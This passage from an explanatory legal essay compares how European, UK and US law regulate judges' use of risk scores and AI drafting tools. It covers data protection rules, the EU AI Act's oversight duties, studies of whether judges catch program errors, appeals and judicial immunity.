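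Agreement also doesn't prove influence. To test for influence, someone could run the program on the judge's files from before she received any scores. If she had already agreed with it in 93 of 100 cases, the score has changed little, and her assessments of risk match the program's. If she had agreed in only 60, it probably influences her a great deal. Neither ruling requires this comparison, although it would give better evidence than a judge's assurance or a percentage of agreement alone.

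A defendant who relied on *SCHUFA* would still need someone to count how often judges follow the score. The probation service and the court have the data for that, but he has only his own file. *Loomis* is easier to apply because everything an appeal court needs is in the record. But an appeal court applying it can't detect a judge who has stopped questioning the score and still writes good reasons.

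### France: a ban without the word "solely"

France had a stricter rule long before the GDPR. Its 1978 data protection act barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing that described a person's profile or personality. Under the current version, Article 47, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. Article 95 repeats the ban for criminal matters.

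The French ban does not contain the word "solely" for courts. A French judge therefore can't make it lawful to base a decision on a score by reading the score critically or adding other grounds. COMPAS would almost certainly be unlawful as a basis for a sentence in France, even if the judge followed it only once. Disputes would be about what it means to base a decision on something. A judge who reads a score, puts it aside and gives unrelated reasons has arguably not based her decision on it, but nobody can tell whether it affected her.

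The ban is also narrow, since it covers only programs that evaluate someone's personality. A program that rates a father's reliability from his messages in a custody case does this, and a chatbot may too if a judge uses it for that purpose, but a program that calculates a flight delay does not.

Other decisions fall under the second part of Article 47, which resembles Article 22. It permits solely automated decisions if they are based on a contract or consent, or if they are administrative decisions with safeguards. It has no exception for courts, so parliament would have to amend the act or pass another law before a French court could issue solely automated judgments against people who hadn't consented.

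### Germany, Estonia and Switzerland

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act adds little to Article 22 for private disputes. Section 37 creates an exception for insurance, for example when an insurer automatically grants a claim in full. German courts must instead look to the codes of procedure for authority, as they do for payment orders, and Estonian courts must do the same.

For criminal matters, section 54 implements Article 11 of the directive. It permits a solely automated decision with adverse legal effects only if a law provides for it. Alone, it would allow parliament to introduce automated convictions by ordinary statute. Article 92 of the Basic Law is the stronger barrier in Germany, at least as the court presidents read it. Data protection law becomes more important for scores and other decision support, which Article 92 does not prevent because a judge still decides. After the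 SCHUFA ruling, the government proposed a new section on scoring, but parliament did not pass it before the February 2025 election.

Article 21 of the Swiss Data Protection Act, in force since September 2023, does not prohibit automated decisions, but it requires organisations to tell people about any fully automated decision that has legal consequences or considerable disadvantages for them. On request, the organisation must let them state their view and have a person review the decision. These duties do not apply if the person consented, or if the decision grants a request connected with a contract. Federal agencies must label their automated decisions.

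Swiss courts are largely outside even this regime. Under Article 2(3), procedural law governs personal data in court proceedings, and the only proceedings the act covers are administrative ones at first instance. A Swiss defendant who objects to a score therefore has to rely on the constitutional right to be heard and the duty to give reasons. The exclusion avoids applying two sets of rules to the same file, but the procedural codes have no equivalent of Article 21 on automated decisions. As a result, a person has clearer rights when an insurer automates a decision than when a court does.

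### The United Kingdom moves away from the EU rule

English law had no special rule on automated decisions until an EU directive of 1995 required one. It then shared Article 22 with the rest of the EU and kept it after Brexit, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR.

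The new articles reverse the default by allowing an organisation to take solely automated decisions on most legal bases if it provides safeguards. It must inform the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. The police and criminal courts have similar rules under a separate part of the legislation.

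The act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling led to the result. A judge who hears the defendant and reads the whole report before agreeing with a score would probably count as meaningfully involved. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment, but it doesn't bind them, and the new definition returns the focus to the person who decides.

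A minister can make regulations, subject to parliament's approval, on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. This helps companies that want certainty, but it is more awkward for courts, because a member of the government could define how closely a judge must examine a program's output before the decision counts as hers.

These rules apply to English judges. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts courts acting in a judicial capacity from most individual rights, including access and correction, but not from the rights concerning automated decisions. As in the EU, the ordinary data protection regulator has no power to supervise courts acting in that capacity.

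This history counts against an explanation based on legal tradition. England followed the EU's rule while EU law required it, then relaxed it once free to do so. Its approach is now closer to that of Switzerland, a civil law country that also permits automated decisions and relies on informing people and allowing review.

### No American counterpart

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. Credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A 1988 federal statute, which comes somewhat closer to Article 22, generally requires agencies that find a suspicious match between two databases to verify it independently and notify the person before they cut a benefit. California has rules on automated decisions by businesses, but these don't apply to courts.

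American defendants therefore rely on due process, as Loomis did. Courts in other states are free to disagree with Wisconsin. The table shows how each system's rules apply to the judge who follows a score in 95 of 100 cases.

| Place | May she carry on? |
|---|---|
| Germany and Estonia | Yes, but the probation service may need a law that authorises the score and provides for human review |
| France | No, if the score is a basis for her rulings |
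| Switzerland | The data protection act has no answer; she must hear the defendant and give reasons |
| England and Wales | Yes, if her own involvement is meaningful |
| Wisconsin | Yes, if each decision has independent reasons and the report contains the warnings |

France has the strictest of these rules and Switzerland the least specific. Both countries have legal codes, but neither rule follows from having one. France wrote its ban in 1978, during a debate about state databases, and Switzerland left its courts to be governed by procedural law.

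### The proposed rewording of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would have stated when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them, and would have kept its three exceptions. The CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, so the change might have made little difference in court, though people can invoke a right more easily than a condition addressed to companies.

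The more practical change would have let a lender argue that an automated decision was "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made it. This would have removed the main obstacle to relying on the contract exception.

Governments were sceptical about the new structure. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the initial text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped it. The Council's compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again began with the right not to be subject to an automated decision. Its recitals kept the Commission's point about contracts and added that a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective programs.

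The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Only then can the two sides start negotiating (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Members of parliament have tabled many amendments. In its *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy alone. The original Article 22 therefore still applied in the EU in early December 2026.

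The change to the contract exception would have little effect on courts, because they decide under statutes. The May draft's recitals could affect litigants more, because they would treat a data protection request as excessive if the person intends to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A court or probation service might use this to refuse a defendant who asks, shortly before his hearing, how a program scored him, even though wanting to challenge the score is a good reason to ask. The draft also leaves the Law Enforcement Directive unchanged, so criminal courts would keep their present rules until the EU adapts that directive separately.

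## What human oversight asks of a judge

A judge who follows a risk score in 95 of 100 cases may agree with it after careful thought or may have stopped thinking about it. Her signature looks the same either way. It shows who answers for the ruling, whereas oversight requires that she could have noticed a mistake and acted on it. That depends on four conditions:

- She has the information to check the output, including the documents behind it.
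- She has the competence to recognise a mistake, which takes knowledge of the law and of where the program tends to fail.
- She has the time to look.
- She has the authority to decide otherwise, without asking permission or fearing for her career.

Suppose a program drafts a dismissal of the Lisbon claim because a bird strike caused two hours of the delay. The judge needs the airline's log to check that figure, which decides the case, and she needs to know the rule in *Pešková* on deducting such delays. If she approves 200 such drafts in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each and will rarely open the log. If her court president holds rewritten drafts against her, she may leave a doubtful one alone even when she has time. She therefore needs information, legal knowledge, time and the freedom to disagree, and she can't make up for lacking one with the others. For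 example, more time won't help her check a score if its calculation is secret.

*Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025) distinguishes a "human-in-the-loop" model, in which AI helps with the facts and parts of the draft, from a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which AI drafts the whole decision for the judge to correct or approve. These labels describe how the work is divided, but they don't determine how much the judge examines. A judge who spends three minutes on a case with AI's help may notice less than one who spends an hour reviewing a decision AI drafted.

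### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and oversight. Annex III lists these systems, and its point 8 covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for an assessment or improves work a person has already finished. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

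Recital 61 of the Act leaves out purely ancillary administrative work and states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law but creates no duty of its own, and no article of the Act requires a judge to approve each decision. A ban on machine judgments in an EU country therefore has to come from its constitution, its procedural codes or data protection law.

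*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company or authority that develops a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

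These two articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well. Neither mentions time, although "support" might include it. Courts have more reason to neglect time than the other conditions, because they buy the software largely to save it. The Act does not require a second person to review a draft judgment, but it is stricter about some other uses. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for the police.

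Article 26 also requires users of high-risk systems to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, which goes further than the English and American guidance for judges. Under Article 86, a person adversely affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A reasoned judgment already contains the main elements, so in court the useful part would be the explanation of what the software did.

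Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The grace period covers further copies of the same model, so a justice ministry could install a drafting program in one court in November 2027, extend it to fifty others, and have until August 2030 to comply. It would lose that time if it significantly redesigned the program, which gives it a reason to delay improvements.

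The amending regulation did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right depends on the classification rules, which also start in December 2027, so litigants will probably get little from it before then.

### Four court tools under the Act

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these rules to particular tools. The consultation on them ended in July, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

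| Tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation of judgments | Not high-risk | It does not affect the outcome of a case |
| Sorting of incoming claims by type | Exempt from the high-risk rules | It is a narrow or preparatory task |
| Draft judgment | High-risk | It interprets facts and applies law |
| Risk score for a criminal court | High-risk, with no exemption | It profiles a person |

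Anonymisation is an easy case for human oversight because a mistake can expose a litigant's address but can't change who wins. Germany's anonymisation program, JANO, went into regular operation in non-criminal courts in December 2025, and heise online reports that such programs already achieve higher hit rates than people in routine tasks.

Sorting software is exempt only if it does nothing else. A program that separates contract claims from inheritance claims is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review every recommendation. The European Commission assesses combined functions as a whole. A program that extracts facts and groups similar cases can be exempt, but if it also suggests passages for the judgment based on the outcomes of earlier cases, the whole program is high-risk. OLGA's grouping of diesel appeals would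 probably be exempt, but FRAUKE's text modules would make that program high-risk.

The draft classifies software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation or workload as ancillary. However, the assignment, as with Bandlimat in Switzerland, can affect the result where judges decide differently.

The guidelines treat payment orders, like draft judgments, as high-risk and give them no exemption. But the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, so a program that follows hand-written rules, as Estonia's may, arguably falls outside it. The Act could then cover a tool that helps a judge read a file but not one that issues orders without anyone reading them.

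The Commission considers a drafting aid exempt if it compares a decision the judge has already written with the file and lists factual questions she has not addressed, as long as it doesn't suggest answers.

The Act also bans the use of AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover risk scores for people who have already been convicted or whom verifiable facts connect with a crime, but the Act classifies those scores as high-risk. A use with that classification may still be unlawful under other rules, so the stricter French ban on basing court decisions on personality profiles continues to apply.

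The largest gap concerns ordinary chatbots. A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, not on what a judge does with it. A court that officially adopts a general chatbot for drafting judgments may take on a provider's duties under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose. The legal consequences are much less clear when a judge pastes a file into a chatbot on her own initiative.

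### Do people catch a program's mistakes?

The best evidence about judges comes from American risk scores. In Virginia, judges who sentence people for nonviolent felonies receive a score based on factors such as the defendant's age, sex and criminal record. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound offenders out of prison. For years, only defendants with 38 points or fewer got a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac could therefore compare nearly identical defendants on either side of the cutoff, as well as sentences before and after Virginia introduced the score.

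Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores affected judges' sentences, which became longer for defendants with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also consistently lenient towards young defendants, whom the program rates as risky because young people reoffend more. The judges were plainly not rubber-stamping the scores. Their departures from the scores probably weren't mistakes, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and the program measures only risk.

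Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program scored arrested people for the risk that they would miss their court date or commit another crime, and recommended whether to require cash bail. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Seeing them made little overall difference to the judge's bail decisions. In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others reported that the recommendations had not made the decisions more accurate, and that the program on its own would have done worse than the judge. This is good evidence that a human decision-maker can improve on a program's decisions, but it comes from one county. Researchers also can't observe whether a person in jail would have missed court if released, so they had to limit the comparison to what they could infer from the data.

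Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who could override a program's recommendations. For about 90% of the judges, the overrides were less accurate than the program, and most judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% improved on the program. Letting judges override a program therefore helps only if they have relevant information that the program lacks.

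A judge can ignore a number more easily than a finished argument from a language model. In a 2025 trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 American law students do six legal tasks using OpenAI's model o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools made the students considerably more productive in most tasks and usually improved their work. But students using o1-preview handed in more invented material, while those using Vincent, which searched legal sources, handed in about as little as those without AI. Checkable sources seem to have helped more than a warning to be careful. The trial tested students rather than judges, though, and the models are now old.

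In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested oversight more directly by giving 44 doctors in Pakistan recommendations from ChatGPT on six patient cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and were free to ignore the recommendations.

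The study was small and tested doctors rather than judges, but its result weakens the case for governments' reliance on training. The German government warned that people tend to trust automated suggestions blindly, according to heise online, and its main response for court staff is more courses. The European Union has also weakened the Act's general rule on AI literacy. Since July 2026, organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 sets a stricter requirement of competence, but it will apply only to people who oversee high-risk systems.

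Courts could repeat the doctors' trial using drafts for closed cases. They would learn more this way than by counting how often judges correct real drafts. In an invented example, a program makes a serious mistake in 5 of 100 drafts and judges catch 2 of them, so 3 wrong judgments go out. A better program makes a serious mistake in only 1 of 100 drafts, but judges pay less attention because they rarely see mistakes. They catch only a fifth of them, so an average of 0.8 wrong judgments per 100 go out. Litigants are better off, although oversight has become worse. The correction rate has fallen from 2% to 0.2%, but a court that knew only this rate couldn't tell whether the program had improved or the judges had stopped reading.

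### Does oversight legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. In his view, the policies still make faulty tools acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame and the agency keeps using the tool. The warnings that *Loomis* requires are open to the same objection, since they let courts keep using the score.

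Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not let a human reviewer excuse a bad program. High-risk systems must also meet standards of accuracy and data quality, and the European Commission states that a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human to the process. This is a good answer in principle, but the provider of a court tool generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body, so the protection depends heavily on how honestly the provider tests the tool.

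Green does not propose removing the human, which would have been worse in Dane County. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence, before it starts, that the planned oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that case. A court could produce such evidence by testing whether its judges catch planted errors under their actual caseload. If they missed most of the errors, the court would have to give them more time, choose a simpler tool or do without one.

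### Appeals and other challenges

Even careful judges miss things, so litigants also depend on other controls. The most familiar is appeal, which looks stronger in continental systems. In France, an ordinary appeal reopens both facts and law. Swiss appeal courts can do the same in larger disputes. German appeal courts accept the first court's findings unless there are specific reasons to doubt them, and American federal appeal courts correct findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong. An invented witness in a draft is therefore more likely to survive an appeal in an American federal court than in a French one.

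The advantage disappears in small cases, which courts are likeliest to automate.

| Place | Can the loser of a claim worth about €400 have the facts examined again? |
|---|---|
| Germany | Only if the trial court permits an appeal |
| Switzerland | Only if a finding is obviously wrong |
| France | No, the only challenge is for legal error |
| Estonia | Only with permission or if the court made a clear mistake |
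| England and Wales | Only with permission, and rarely in full |
| California small claims court | Yes, in a new hearing, but only if the loser was the defendant |

German criminal procedure allows less review of the facts in more serious cases. Someone convicted of theft in a local court can get a complete new trial, but someone convicted of murder can challenge the judgment only for legal error. The appeal judges in a murder case normally work from the findings in the judgment, so they might never discover that software had summarised the evidence wrongly.

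Common law courts rely more on the parties to expose mistakes. A lawyer can call an expert on the program and cross-examine the other side's expert. This works well when both sides have money and access to the program, but poorly when the calculation is a trade secret or the defendant can't pay an expert. It also rarely happens in American criminal cases, because more than nine in ten convictions follow a guilty plea. In continental Europe, a judge can order an examination of the software without waiting for a party to ask, but has to suspect a problem first.

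This difference between the traditions affects which AI tools the AI Act treats as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, so the AI tools that expert uses to prepare a report can be high-risk. Point 8 does not cover tools used by the parties' lawyers or their own experts. German and French courts usually appoint the expert, whereas in Ireland, an EU member with a common law system, the parties usually do. The same program for analysing a car accident could therefore be high-risk in a German trial but outside point 8 in an Irish one.

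Published judgments let outsiders look for patterns that no single litigant can see, such as the same mistaken paragraph in hundreds of rulings. This works best where courts publish nearly everything. German courts publish only a small share of their decisions, which makes such patterns harder to find. France publishes far more but forbids analysis of named judges. A published judgment also shows only the final text, so finding out whether the judge changed a draft or merely signed it would require comparing the draft with the judgment.

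### Audit, discipline and damages

Only an audit can make that comparison across many cases. The AI Act will require users to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Each member state must also name an authority to supervise court tools, but that authority may not interfere with judges' work. It can check whether a program is accurate, but it could hardly investigate whether a particular judge reads the drafts. That is the courts' task. The logs would help them, but a court president could also use them to pressure individual judges. Publishing only combined results for each court would reduce this danger.

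The United States has no comparable authority, but it has produced much better evidence. Officials in Virginia and Dane County let researchers study judges' real decisions, and those in Dane County also let them randomize who saw the score. Legal codes don't prevent European courts from running such studies with volunteers.

An individual judge can be disciplined, but only with proof of misconduct. Career judges in Germany and France have superiors who appraise them, so someone is more likely to notice carelessness. A German judge who deliberately bends the law commits a crime, but hastily approving a bad draft is unlikely to qualify. American federal judges have no superiors who appraise them, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. Judge Wingate, whose order relied on witnesses who may not exist, lost the case but received no sanction from the Fifth Circuit.

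Litigants can rarely sue a judge for damages. American judges are immune from such claims even if they act maliciously, unless the act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided in August 2026, T. Matthew Phillips sued Nevada state judge Mari Parlade in federal court, alleging that she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" for a ruling in his case, without any human thought. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because a judge who delegates the entire decision is not judging.

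Berman (2026) reports in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that the court rejected this argument. The court asked whether the act was a normal judicial function, took place in chambers, and concerned a pending case, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Parlade's ruling in Phillips's own case met this test, regardless of how she had arrived at it, and the court dismissed the claim for good.

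The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. A court considering immunity at this stage assumes the allegations are true, and Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. The court also did not decide whether a judge may use AI this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself, may now have to explain why he is not a "vexatious litigant". A stronger plaintiff would probably have lost too. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court granted immunity to a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing and without her knowledge.

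Judicial immunity protects judges from losing parties who want revenge. It blocks only claims for damages, so parties can still appeal or complain about misconduct. But immunity depends on the type of act, not on how the judge performed it, so it doesn't distinguish a judge who oversees a program from one who only signs its output.

Civil law countries reach nearly the same result by statute. Estonia, like Germany, compensates people for a wrong judgment only if the judge committed a crime. France makes the state liable for gross fault in the running of its courts, and such fault is easier to prove against an institution than against a person. The Court of Justice held in *Köbler* (2003) that an EU member state must also pay if its highest court manifestly breaches EU law. This applies whether or not software contributed to the mistake.

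The remaining party to sue is the software company. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. They cover injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial loss, so a passenger who loses €400 because a court's program misread a log gets nothing from the program's maker. The justice ministry that bought the program could demand compensation under its contract, but only for its own losses.
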